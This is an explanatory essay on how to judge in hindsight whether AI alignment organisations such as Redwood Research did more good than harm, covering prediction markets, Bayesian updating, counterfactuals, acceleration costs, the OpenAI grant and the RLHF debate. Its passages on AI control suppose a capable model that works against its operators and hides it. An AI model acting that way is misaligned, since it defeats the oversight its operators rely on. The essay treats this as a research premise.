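# Judging in hindsight whether an AI alignment organisation did more good than harm

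## What the question asks and what can be observed

An AI alignment organisation's stated purpose is to make advanced AI systems pursue what people intend, or to reduce the danger if they do not. Some are small non-profits, some are university groups, and some are teams inside the companies that build the systems. They study how AI models work, test them for dangerous behaviour, train new researchers and advise companies and governments. Donors pay for much of this work in the hope of preventing a disaster that may be years away or may never happen.

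Critics most often accuse alignment organisations of acceleration, meaning that their work makes more capable AI arrive sooner. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a course that prepares people for safety research prepares them just as well for jobs at AI companies. An organisation could therefore publish good research for five years and still leave the world worse off. People who follow the field have started to ask, and bet on, how particular organisations will look after about five years.

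Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is one of them. It began with adversarial training (training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail) and interpretability (working out from a network's internals how it produces its output). It later turned to AI control, the search for ways to get useful work from a model safely even if the model is working against its operators. A market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, is titled "By 2028, will I think Redwood Research has been net-good for the world?" The market stood at 83% in a listing copied in June 2026.

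The market's title includes the words "will I think", so the 83% figure is a forecast of one person's future opinion, not the chance that Redwood has done more good than harm. Other markets are also bets on one person's opinion. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a list of one user's markets, includes one on what the user tailcalled will think of infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical research programme in alignment.

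### Questions, criteria and prices

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a fixed set of possible answers and, usually, a deadline. Its resolution criteria are the rules, written in advance, for deciding the answer. One example is Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can learn and apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems, much as a person can. The answer is YES if somebody creates such a system and publicly announces it before 1 January 2028. In a copy from May 2026, the probability of YES was 15%. Anyone can check whether an announcement took place. People may disagree about whether the announced system fits the definition, but they can all look at the system.

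The Redwood question has no such object, and Manifold's rules permit that. Manifold's explanation of the site includes a question about Taiwan's quarantine rules and a personal one about whether the user will enjoy a trip there. Users generally settle the questions they write, according to *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a critique of the site, though moderators can reverse a decision they find unjustified. A panel, a named expert or a fixed procedure could settle a question instead.

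A prediction market attaches a price to each answer. Traders buy shares in YES or NO, and a share pays 1 unit if its answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. In an example from *Manifold Markets*, a short guide to the site, a trader puts 10 units of play money on YES when the market is at 20% and receives 53 shares, at about 0.19 each. If the answer is YES, she collects 53 units, and if it is NO, she loses her 10. She doesn't have to find anyone to take the other side because the site uses an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it as people trade, according to the wiki article *Manifold (prediction market)*.

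Prices behave like probabilities because people trade when they disagree with them. Suppose YES costs 0.83. A trader who thinks the chance of YES is 90% expects to get back 0.90 per share, a gain of 0.07, so she buys and pushes the price up. Another trader who thinks it is 70% buys NO for 0.17, expecting 0.30 back, and pushes the price of YES down. The price settles when nobody thinks further trading is worth the trouble. It is then an average of traders' opinions, with more weight given to those who stake more.

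A market's past accuracy helps show how far to trust such an average. A forecaster or market is well calibrated if about 70% of the things it gives a 70% chance actually happen. Manifold's *Will GiveWell exist in 2031?* carries the site's standard claim that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted*, a friendly account of one of the site's markets, points to an analysis by Vincent Luczkow that checks calibration by grouping past markets by price. In Complex Systems' *Betting on the future via prediction markets, with Stephen Grugett of Manifold*, Grugett, who runs the company, said the system works surprisingly well with play money. Most of this evidence comes from people who want the site to do well. It also covers the site as a whole, which mixes questions about elections and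 product launches with questions about somebody's state of mind.

For a single market, the number of traders and the time until it resolves matter more than the average. A Manifold user who proposed a bonus for trading in neglected markets wrote that many questions struggle to attract even five traders and that calibration stabilises somewhere between 10 and 20. A trader who buys YES at 0.83 and waits until 2028 earns at most 0.17, a total return of about 20%. She may therefore leave a price alone even if she thinks it is too low, because she can earn a quicker return on her play money elsewhere.

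Another problem, which more traders would not fix, is that calibration only compares prices with how questions were settled. If users settle questions by their own opinion, a market's 70% forecasts are perfectly calibrated when 70% of them are settled as YES, whether or not those opinions are right.

### Effect, evidence and verdict

The Redwood question, then, runs together three things that can come apart.

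An organisation's net effect is all the good it caused minus all the harm, compared with what would have happened if it had not existed or not acted (the counterfactual). The net effect is a fact about the world even if nobody ever learns it.

The evidence is whatever people can obtain by the deadline, including papers, how others used them, spending, incidents and insiders' memories. Some of it exists only because someone recorded it. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, for example, Shlegeris and Greenblatt discussed the organisation's past, and Shlegeris wrote that he was glad to have a public record of it. Such a record is useful, but the people who chose what went into it also have a stake in how the organisation is judged.

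The verdict is what the judge declares, the judge being the person, panel or procedure that applies the resolution criteria.

Suppose an organisation privately warns an AI company about a flaw in a model, and the company holds back a release that would have done enormous damage. The organisation's net effect is strongly good. But the warning is confidential, and at the five-year mark the public knows only that the organisation published a training method and that two companies used it to sell more capable models. This evidence suggests mild harm. The judge has not followed any of this closely, but she declares the organisation net good because she has met several of the staff and thinks they are careful and honest. Her verdict matches the net effect by luck. A forecaster who read the public record carefully and bet on NO would lose, and would learn the wrong lesson about how to read evidence.

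The two gaps need different remedies. Better criteria and a more diligent judge can bring the verdict closer to the evidence, but only more evidence can help with the confidential warning. Some of that evidence will never exist, because nobody keeps records of accidents that did not happen.

Manifold's *Will some piece of AI capabilities research done in 2023 or after* is a market on whether any such work will do alignment research more good than harm. In the comments, one trader asked who would judge this. The reply was that experts would presumably discuss the matter before the closing date, and that the answer would be NO if nobody had made a convincing argument for any piece of research by then. This rule changes the bet to whether somebody makes an argument and whether it convinces the person who settles the market. Research that helped a great deal would still count as NO if nobody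 made the case for it.

An honest judge with a clear view can still surprise people who bet on the verdict. A Manifold user asked whether they would come to see the alignment of automated AI research as a priority for the field, and resolved the question as NO because they doubted the area could absorb as many researchers as interpretability. They still called the work very important, so a trader could have correctly predicted their enthusiasm and lost the bet.

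### Moving a probability and scoring it

Evidence rarely settles whether an organisation did good, so the practical matter is how far a given observation should move somebody's opinion. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3:1 on a claim mean that it is three times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 3/(3+1), or 75%. The rule is:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

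The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a donor puts the odds that an organisation has been net good at 1:1. Then a large AI company adopts the organisation's testing method. She thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if the organisation is net good and 20% if it is not. The ratio is 60/20, or 3, so her odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and her probability from 50% to 75%.

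She then learns that the company also used the method to speed up its next model. She thinks this is half as likely if the organisation is net good as if it is not. The ratio is 1/2, so her odds fall to 3:2, or 60%. She has to estimate this second ratio given what she already knows. If she reads three newspaper articles about the same adoption and multiplies by 3 each time, she counts one event three times and wrongly ends up at 27:1, or about 96%.

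An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds. An organisation's glowing annual report has a ratio close to 1, since a good organisation and a bad one would both publish it. Someone who started at even odds would need observations with a combined ratio of about 5 to reach a probability of 83%, which is odds of nearly 5:1.

The same news can have quite different likelihood ratios for the net effect and the verdict. If the creator of the Redwood market took a job at Redwood, that would tell us hardly anything about whether Redwood has helped the world, but it would be strong evidence of what the creator will say in 2028. Traders would therefore be right to push the price up.

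The usual way to score a forecast once its question has settled is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If p is the forecast probability of YES, and o is 1 when the answer is YES and 0 when it is NO, the score is (p − o)², and lower is better. A forecast of 83% scores 0.03 if the answer is YES and 0.69 if it is NO. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

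The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best score she can expect by reporting what she really believes. If her true belief is q and she reports p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on her report, and the squared term reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. If her belief is 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%. Some sensible-looking rules reward exaggeration instead. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for the exaggerated one.

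In the formula, o is again the verdict. In the invented case above, the forecaster who read the public record and put 20% on YES gets a bad score of 0.64.

### Who needs the answer, and what stands in the way

Donors have the most obvious use for such judgements, since money they grant to one organisation can't go to another. Donors are also judged themselves. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* rates the Survival and Flourishing Fund highly for backing most of the work that looks really useful, and presents this as opinion. The same fund has given Manifold more than $340,000, according to *Manifold (prediction market)*. The field is small, so a judge with no ties to anyone in it may be hard to find.

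A donor should still be careful with a verdict on the past. Her money pays for next year's work, and an organisation may have done its best work already.

A researcher who expects to spend five years at an organisation might want to write down at the start what evidence would make her leave. Critics need definite criteria as much as supporters do, because a vague charge that an organisation sped up AI development is as hard to refute as a vague claim that it averted disaster. A regulator deciding whether to rely on an organisation's tests or advice can often settle for knowing whether the tests measure what the organisation claims they measure.

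Nobody can observe what would have happened without Redwood. Its researchers would have worked somewhere else, perhaps on the same problems a year later, or perhaps on making models more capable. How much credit or blame Redwood deserves depends heavily on what they would have done instead.

An organisation's case for doing good also depends on certain beliefs, its key claims. The case for AI control, for example, rests on the belief that a highly capable model might work against its operators and hide that it is doing so. Researchers can test control methods on the models they have, but five years of good results on weaker models may provide little evidence about whether the methods would work against much more capable systems.

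AI timelines, the forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level, make both problems worse. The Redwood question and the AGI question end at roughly the same time. The AGI question was priced at 15%, so traders thought the verdict on Redwood would likely be due before anybody had announced the kind of system that worries alignment researchers most. The judge would then be assessing preparations for something that had not yet happened.

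If such a system instead came early and ended in catastrophe, there might be nobody left to settle the bet. The creator of Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060* wrote that most questions of this kind will probably never pay out for that reason. Their prices, the creator wrote, mainly reflect people who are willing to tie up their play money indefinitely and people who trade on short-term shifts of opinion. The creator's workaround was to close the question after about a week, cancel every trade, and settle the answers in 2060.

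## Choosing the comparison and adding up good and harm

Two people can agree about everything Redwood Research has done and still disagree about whether it has been net good. One may care only about the risk of catastrophe, while the other also counts the medicines that faster AI might bring. They may also disagree about whether, without Redwood, nobody would have done its research or the same people would have done much the same work at a university. The phrase "net good for the world" doesn't settle these questions, and different answers can change whether Redwood is judged to have done more good than harm.

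### Good for whom, and on what scale

Alignment organisations mostly justify their work by the disasters it might prevent, so the natural measure of their effect is the change in the probability of an AI catastrophe, in percentage points. An organisation that lowers the probability from 10% to 9.9% has done 0.1 points of good. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that reduction saves eight million lives on average. A judge can measure harm in the same unit and subtract it from the good.

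The person who writes the question has to say whose good counts, because two judges can agree on the facts and still reach different verdicts. Someone with an incurable disease may gain from faster AI even if it is somewhat more dangerous, and a judge who counts such gains will treat acceleration as partly a benefit. A judge who gives great weight to people who could live in later centuries will care about little except humanity's survival.

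Nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe directly, and people's estimates of it change a lot. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. That fall of at least 32 points is more than 300 times the 0.10 points in the example. A judge who subtracted her estimate at the end of the window from her estimate at the start would mostly be measuring her own change of mind. She should instead use only the beliefs she holds at the end to estimate how much higher or lower the risk would be without the organisation.

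The person judging also has to choose between judging by results and judging by what people could have known when they acted. Suppose an organisation publishes a dangerous technique that any sensible reviewer would have told it to keep secret, and by luck nobody misuses it. The organisation acted badly even though it did no harm. A donor deciding whom to trust with next year's money should care about that bad decision. A prediction market on whether the world is better off depends on results, although after five years the only result available may be a risk that looks higher or lower than it otherwise would.

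### Compared with what

If a hypothetical organisation's research lowered the risk by 0.10 points, and nobody would have done that research otherwise, the organisation's net effect is +0.10 points.

But without the organisation, its researchers would have worked elsewhere. If they had gone to a university and reduced the risk by 0.06 points there, the organisation's effect would be +0.04. Its donors might also have funded another group, which would have lowered the risk by a further 0.05 points. The world without the organisation would then have 0.11 points of risk reduction, and the organisation's effect would be −0.01, even though its own work is the same in both calculations.

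Donors need to compare the organisation with the next best use of their money, and a researcher deciding where to work needs to compare it with her next best job. For a public question about whether an organisation was good for the world, the most literal comparison is with a world in which it never opened and everyone else did whatever they would then have done. By that comparison the invented organisation was slightly bad, but few people would call it harmful merely because its donors had a better option. A question writer who doesn't want missed opportunities to count as harm should say so.

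Whichever comparison an evaluator picks, she has to apply it to both the good and the harm. Supporters may be tempted to say that nobody else would have done an organisation's useful research but that anybody would have made the product that came out of it, and critics may claim the reverse. The claim about the research and the claim about the product each need their own evidence, because sometimes only one of them is true.

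### How an organisation changes the risk

Research is the most obvious way an alignment organisation can do good or harm. It can produce safer training methods and better tests, but it can also make models more useful and bring in money for more powerful ones. An organisation can influence an AI company through its staff, its advice or a seat on the board, but these ties can also make the company look more careful than it is, which helps it recruit. In policy, an organisation might get a testing requirement passed, or it might convince a government that AI is so important that it must build the most powerful systems first. Publicity can also do harm, because a warning that AI could become enormously powerful will attract some people who want to own it.

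Organisations also train people, who may end up in capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI systems more able. A defender of MATS, a programme that prepares people for alignment research, answered this worry with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and the programme sends 500 people to each side, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. Assuming that half go into capabilities work is very pessimistic, since the programme reports that only 1.4% of its former participants do such work.

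The ratio is a poor measure of risk, however. In the example, safety work grows by 50% and capabilities work by 5%. Whether the world is safer depends on how much sooner dangerous systems arrive because of that 5%. The figure of 1.4% also depends on what people call capabilities work, and people at an AI company can use that label loosely.

These channels overlap, so a judge has to count each effect only once. If an organisation trains a researcher who invents a test, and a company adopts that test, the judge should count one reduction in risk, not three.

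### What a week costs

Acceleration is the harm that most often decides the sign. As an illustration, suppose an organisation's research lowers the risk by 0.10 points, and the organisation also brings transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) forward by one week. The sum is:

net effect = risk reduction from research − weeks of acceleration × cost of a week

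Suppose informed people put the cost of losing one week of preparation anywhere between 0.01 and 0.30 points.

| Cost of one week (points) | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.09 |
| 0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 0.30 | −0.20 |

The net effect changes sign at 0.10, which is well inside the range. Better evidence about the organisation's research won't help much here, because the disagreement is about how much good the world would have done with an extra week.

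The length of the acceleration matters just as much. If it was three days, the worst case in the table improves to about −0.03. If it was six months, even the lowest harm per week gives −0.16. In real disputes, people disagree about both the length and the harm per week, as they did over one of the best-documented grants in the field.

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a funder now called Coefficient Giving, explained why it had recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit. The money was general support, at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work.

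Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, although it thought general support would probably do some good by itself. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and Google's DeepMind clearly fitted this description. It argued that such organisations would be essential for giving safety researchers a good place to work, making their field respectable and shaping policy if transformative AI looked near. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

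The funder also said it made the grant so large because it was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only worked on reducing risk. And since nobody could plan well ten or more years ahead, being in a position to react to events seemed more valuable than any single line of research.

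The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the funder and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication. It contains no estimate of how much the grant might speed up AI development, and no discussion of whether speeding it up would be harmful.

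The funder planned an in-depth review at the end of the three-year grant. The key questions for renewal would be whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing AI risk "and/or" whether the funder's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one. This was a better test than most donors set, but its two halves use different counterfactuals. The first compares the world with a world without OpenAI, and the second compares OpenAI with how it would have been without the funder's board member and $30 million. The grant could therefore pass the second half even if OpenAI failed the first. The funder also planned to ask whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups likely to make progress towards transformative AI, so the funder would have counted as success something that critics count as harm.

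OpenPhil's three-year grant to OpenAI ended in 2020. In *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, Magnuson (2022) reported searching the funder's website and elsewhere without finding a review, and nobody who replied produced one. Magnuson also found no further grants to OpenAI in the funder's database and guessed that OpenAI had failed the test. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, pointed to another explanation. OpenAI had become a limited-profit company in 2019 and could raise money elsewhere, so a donor's money would have done less there even if OpenAI was doing well. The lack of a second grant is therefore weak evidence either way.

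When Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the grant in a 2023 interview, Karnofsky said that faster AI progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been a negative force. He defended the grant separately, saying that much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. A copy of the transcript that circulated in an online discussion garbles the sentence in which he ranked the grant against others. He probably meant that it was one of the better ones, but one reader of that copy concluded that he was very uncertain.

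### A faster race against a greater focus on safety

In that same discussion, a defender called the grant quite likely the best the funder had ever made, because it bought influence at a low price. A critic answered that if the grant had contributed even 0.001% to speeding up the race between AI companies, it could still be strongly net negative. The reply was that making the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be an amazingly good trade. The critic liked this argument but thought a speed-up of 0.1% would probably outweigh the 5%, though a decent counterargument could reverse that opinion.

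The two sides were using percentages of different things, so it helps to convert them to points of risk. Assume, for illustration, that transformative AI was ten years away. Then 0.001% of that time is about 53 minutes and 0.1% is about three and a half days. Assume also that all of OpenAI's alignment work lowers the risk by 1 point, so 5% more of it lowers the risk by another 0.05 points. At the table's highest estimate of harm, 0.30 points a week, 53 minutes add less than 0.002 points, and the trade is indeed excellent. Three and a half days add between 0.005 and 0.16 points, so the answer again depends on the estimate of harm per week.

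The defender then said that people with altruistic motives working at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by something like six months to three years, and that the grant had encouraged some of them to work there by seeming to endorse the company. The defender added that the grant was not responsible for most of them being there, and that their presence was probably good on balance. Still, if the grant caused 1% of a six-month acceleration, it brought powerful AI forward by nearly two days, about 50 times the 53 minutes in the original example. At a loss of 0.30 points a week, that is about 0.08 points, more than the 0.05 gained from the greater focus on alignment.

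People kept changing their minds as events unfolded. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years, and one participant said the grant had proved worthwhile. Another pointed out that the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. Computing power used in training was growing about 4.2-fold a year, and at that rate the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 total.

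In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Karnofsky had already left the board, citing a possible conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, now his wife, had helped to launch the rival company Anthropic. Critics took Altman's return as proof that the board seat had achieved little. A defender replied that prediction markets had given Altman a real chance of staying away, and that the critics would have praised the grant if he had. The seat gave safety-minded people a chance to act, but their attempt failed, so the verdict again depends on whether the grant is judged by its results or by what could be foreseen.

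Critics also said the $30 million could instead have funded an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment non-profit, for roughly a decade. But in a later debate, one participant argued that MIRI was still planning in 2016 to build a powerful AI with a small team. His evidence was a former employee's account and a plan from about 2013 that he could not remember MIRI retracting. If he is right, that alternative also risked speeding up AI development.

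### Christiano on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to give answers the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI as alignment research. OpenAI then used it in ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022 and set off a rush of investment.

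Two months later, Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers could not study the harder problems of alignment productively until somebody had implemented the basic solution, and that more ambitious methods used the same ingredients. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

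Christiano also doubted that delay helped much. He argued that if researchers avoid making models useful, people underestimate what the models can do. When they find out, investment rises sharply, and progress is faster and more abrupt than it would have been. Alignment researchers call this unused potential an overhang. Christiano thought this effect cancelled most of the benefit of going slower. He also thought most useful safety work would happen once systems were closer to being dangerous, so losing a week in 2018 mattered little.

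Oliver Habryka, a critic of the work, replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and that most of its success came from RLHF. He argued that no other company focused on capabilities had set up RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, whose staff partly came from the same team. He also remembered researchers telling him that their RLHF work mattered because others probably wouldn't do it. If so, they could not excuse the acceleration by saying that others would have done the same work anyway.

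Christiano answered that ChatGPT went viral because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed by GPT-4's release at the latest, and that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. According to another comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without help.

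Some evidence counts against the claim that RLHF made little difference. OpenAI reported that its human raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with RLHF to one more than 100 times larger trained without it. The researcher Beth Barnes has cautioned that this probably overstates the gain, because the smaller model had learned to please those same raters. The comparison also measures quality, while the dispute is about how much sooner RLHF brought products out. A method can greatly improve a product and still bring it forward by only a few months if someone else was about to discover the method.

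### Ngo's charge against the field

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) extends the criticism to the whole field. Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance capabilities at the three leading companies that the distinction between alignment and capabilities work has lost most of its meaning.

At OpenAI, he writes, Dario Amodei led the scaling up to GPT-3, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed stronger models. Colleagues justified WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as a way to make models more honest, and ChatGPT inherited much of its code. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and helped persuade it to take large language models seriously. Anthropic's first published paper presented building a general-purpose assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

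Ngo thinks the overhang argument made it too easy for each group to defend speeding up its own part of AI development. A group could assume that something else, such as the supply of chips, would limit the overall pace. Once people have used the argument for algorithms, investment and public awareness, there is little left that could limit it. This is a good objection to the habit of arguing this way, though it doesn't show that any particular use of the argument was wrong.

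Much of his history rests on his own memory and on what colleagues told him. He has withdrawn one claim, about Amodei's unwillingness to hold back a paper, after seeing more evidence. He also says he is not confident that acceleration has been bad for the world, because he can't reason reliably on that scale. He is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power. Citing him as having shown that the field was net harmful overstates his claim.

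One reply to him is that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment. If so, almost any serious effort would have advanced capabilities more, and the imbalance was a mistake only if some feasible plan offered a better ratio. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) looks for such plans and finds few. For instance, the leading companies might have agreed to stop together at a fixed level of capability. But safety-minded people had lost most of their political battles inside OpenAI, and by July 2025 xAI, which would have been outside the agreement, had nearly caught up. The field may have had too few committed people to win.

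That reply is stronger against the charge of bad strategy than against the charge of harm. Even if no plan would have succeeded, some of these researchers could have stayed out of the companies, and judging the harm still requires a comparison with that world. Such restraint would have been hard to reward. A researcher commenting on Ngo's post wrote that in early 2023 his group had several ideas for making language models more capable and chose not to write them up. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and he said people get almost no credit for steps they don't take.

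Others defend Anthropic on the grounds that it has done more good alignment work than the company that would otherwise be in its place, and is more likely to support a pause. Ngo objects that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI helped create the race that Anthropic now claims to be making safer. Both can be right because their comparisons start at different times. Anthropic may well look good if the comparison starts with its founding in 2021 and takes OpenAI's lead as given, but if it starts in 2016 and covers the same group of people, their contribution to that lead counts against them.

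### Dividing the credit

The defence that somebody else would have done it is unreliable when that somebody else is making the same argument. Ngo says this happened with ChatGPT, since the main people who might have launched such a product first were also alignment researchers. Suppose that two companies are each ready to launch, and that the risk rises by 0.10 points if at least one does. If both launch, each has a counterfactual effect of zero, because the other would have caused the harm anyway, yet the risk is still 0.10 points higher.

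The opposite happens when both actors are necessary. Suppose an alignment organisation invents a test and a company adopts it, which lowers the risk by 0.10 points, and neither could have lowered it alone. Without either one of them, there would have been no reduction, so each gets a counterfactual credit of 0.10. The credits add up to 0.20, twice the actual reduction.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing such totals in 1953. Imagine the actors joining one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. With two actors, A and B, and v standing for what a group achieves:

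A's share = ½ × v(A) + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

In the test example, the organisation adds nothing if it arrives first and 0.10 if it arrives second. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.05, and the company's is the same. The two companies that were both ready to launch each get 0.05 points of harm. The Shapley values of everyone involved always add up to the total good or harm.

In a related complaint against Habryka, Christiano wrote that the credit people give to OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's money and so on adds up to far more than the variation in AI investment to be explained. That is a fair objection to anyone dividing a total into shares, but it doesn't refute a counterfactual claim, because several things can each have been necessary for the same result.

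An organisation's Shapley value depends on which contributors are counted. If the test also needed a donor, each of the three gets 0.033 points, although the organisation did the same thing as before. Shapley values can also mislead decision-makers. A donor who pays for a second team to do what a first team would have done anyway gets half the credit but changes nothing. Counterfactual credit is the right measure of the net effect, because the net effect is a comparison with the world without the organisation. The Shapley value is useful for assessing several organisations at once, because it avoids counting the same success in full for each of them or excusing them all from the same harm.

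### Effects nobody can foresee

All these sums leave out an action's more distant effects. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and so makes possible Hitler's birth a hundred generations later. Small actions change who meets whom and which children are born, and those changes spread for as long as there are people. Lenman concluded that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, and that we are clueless about whether that total is good or bad.

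The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. Sparing a stranger is as likely to prevent a tyrant as to produce one, so the act can be judged by its foreseeable effects. Lenman doubted that we can treat the two outcomes as equally likely just because we have no evidence favouring either. Hilary Greaves defended the reply for ordinary cases in 2016. But it works only for judgements based on what could be foreseen. The actual effects of sparing the woman did not cancel out, and a judge who goes strictly by total results would need to know them.

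Greaves also described a harder kind of case, in which there are definite reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no obvious way to weigh them. Acceleration fits her description well. It leaves less time to prepare, but it may also reduce an overhang or put a more careful company in the lead. These arguments are specific and each has its own evidence, and there is no reason to think that they balance.

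One response is to make a best guess anyway and accept that it will be unstable. Another is to work with a range of probabilities. If every reasonable estimate puts the net effect above zero, the organisation did more good than harm. If the estimates run from +0.09 to −0.20, there is no fact-based reason to prefer either answer. A question writer can also count only some effects, such as those on the risk of catastrophe over the next twenty years, which makes the question easier to answer but narrower.

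Cluelessness doesn't favour critics over supporters, because the organisation's absence would also have had unforeseeable effects, and nobody knows whether those would have been better.

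## Finding out what the organisation changed

After choosing a comparison, a judge still has to find out what the organisation changed. The easiest evidence to collect, such as a list of papers, mostly shows what it did.

### From a paper to a safer system

Evidence about an organisation comes at four levels. The weakest concerns its outputs, such as papers, software and trained people. Stronger evidence shows that somebody else used those outputs. Evidence that this use would not have happened without the organisation is stronger still. The strongest evidence shows a change in how companies build AI systems or how governments regulate them.

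There is some evidence at most of these levels for a grant programme run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In 2015 FLI invited researchers to propose work on making AI robust and beneficial, and funded 37 projects. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, and its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the results after about a year and a half.

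FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by its grantees and 87 workshops that they had organised or joined. Anyone can check these counts, but they don't show that the papers were useful, or that the researchers would have worked on something else without the money. Open Philanthropy became more worried that some applicants were calling their research AI safety work when they would have done it anyway.

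There were also signs that US government agencies had taken up FLI's ideas. The National Science Foundation put wording similar to FLI's into one of its calls for proposals after the AI researcher Stuart Russell argued for it. An official had contacted Russell partly because of an open letter from FLI, but Open Philanthropy could not tell whether FLI's grant programme had played any part. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link to an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had no specific evidence. The agencies may have followed FLI, or they and FLI may have responded to the same growing interest in the subject.

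Open Philanthropy knew more about what would have happened without its money, because its staff had helped run the selection. About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line when it decided to contribute. Six of those eight later went fairly well, though FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants. Since the programme would have gone ahead regardless, Open Philanthropy thought its money had probably added little to the wider benefits, such as making safety research more respectable.

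The review doesn't identify any AI system that anyone built differently because of the programme. Eighteen months was probably too short for that. A change in practice wouldn't guarantee lower risk either, since a company might adopt a safety test and then release its model sooner because it passed.

### Testing one causal claim

Many alignment organisations would most like to prove that an AI company adopted a safety method because of them. Political scientists use a technique called process tracing to examine claims like this about a single case. They look for evidence of the steps by which the cause would have led to the effect, and ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were false.

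Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test in 1997. They are easiest to understand as likelihood ratios. If a piece of evidence has probability a of turning up when the claim is true and b when it is false, finding it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by a/b. Searching for it without finding it multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − b).

Suppose an organisation publishes a method for monitoring AI models, and a company starts using it two years later. The probabilities in this table are invented.

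| Test | Evidence | a | b | Odds multiply by, if found | Odds multiply by, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The company's head of safety has praised the organisation | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | The company's engineers knew of the method before choosing it | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | An internal memo gives the organisation's paper as the reason | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |
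| Doubly decisive | A complete log of decisions traces the choice to the organisation | 0.95 | 0.02 | 48 | 0.05 |

Straw-in-the-wind evidence only slightly changes the odds that a claim is true. Failing a hoop test rules a claim out, but many false claims pass, since engineers hear of plenty of methods that don't influence them. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports a claim, but there is often none even when the claim is true. A doubly decisive test would confirm a claim or rule it out, but it needs complete logs, which few companies keep and even fewer would show to an outsider.

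Suppose the evaluator starts at odds of 1:3, or 25%. She finds the public praise and learns that the engineers knew of the method, which brings her to about 49%. If she then finds the memo, she reaches 93%. If she searches all the company's files and finds no memo, she drops to 40%.

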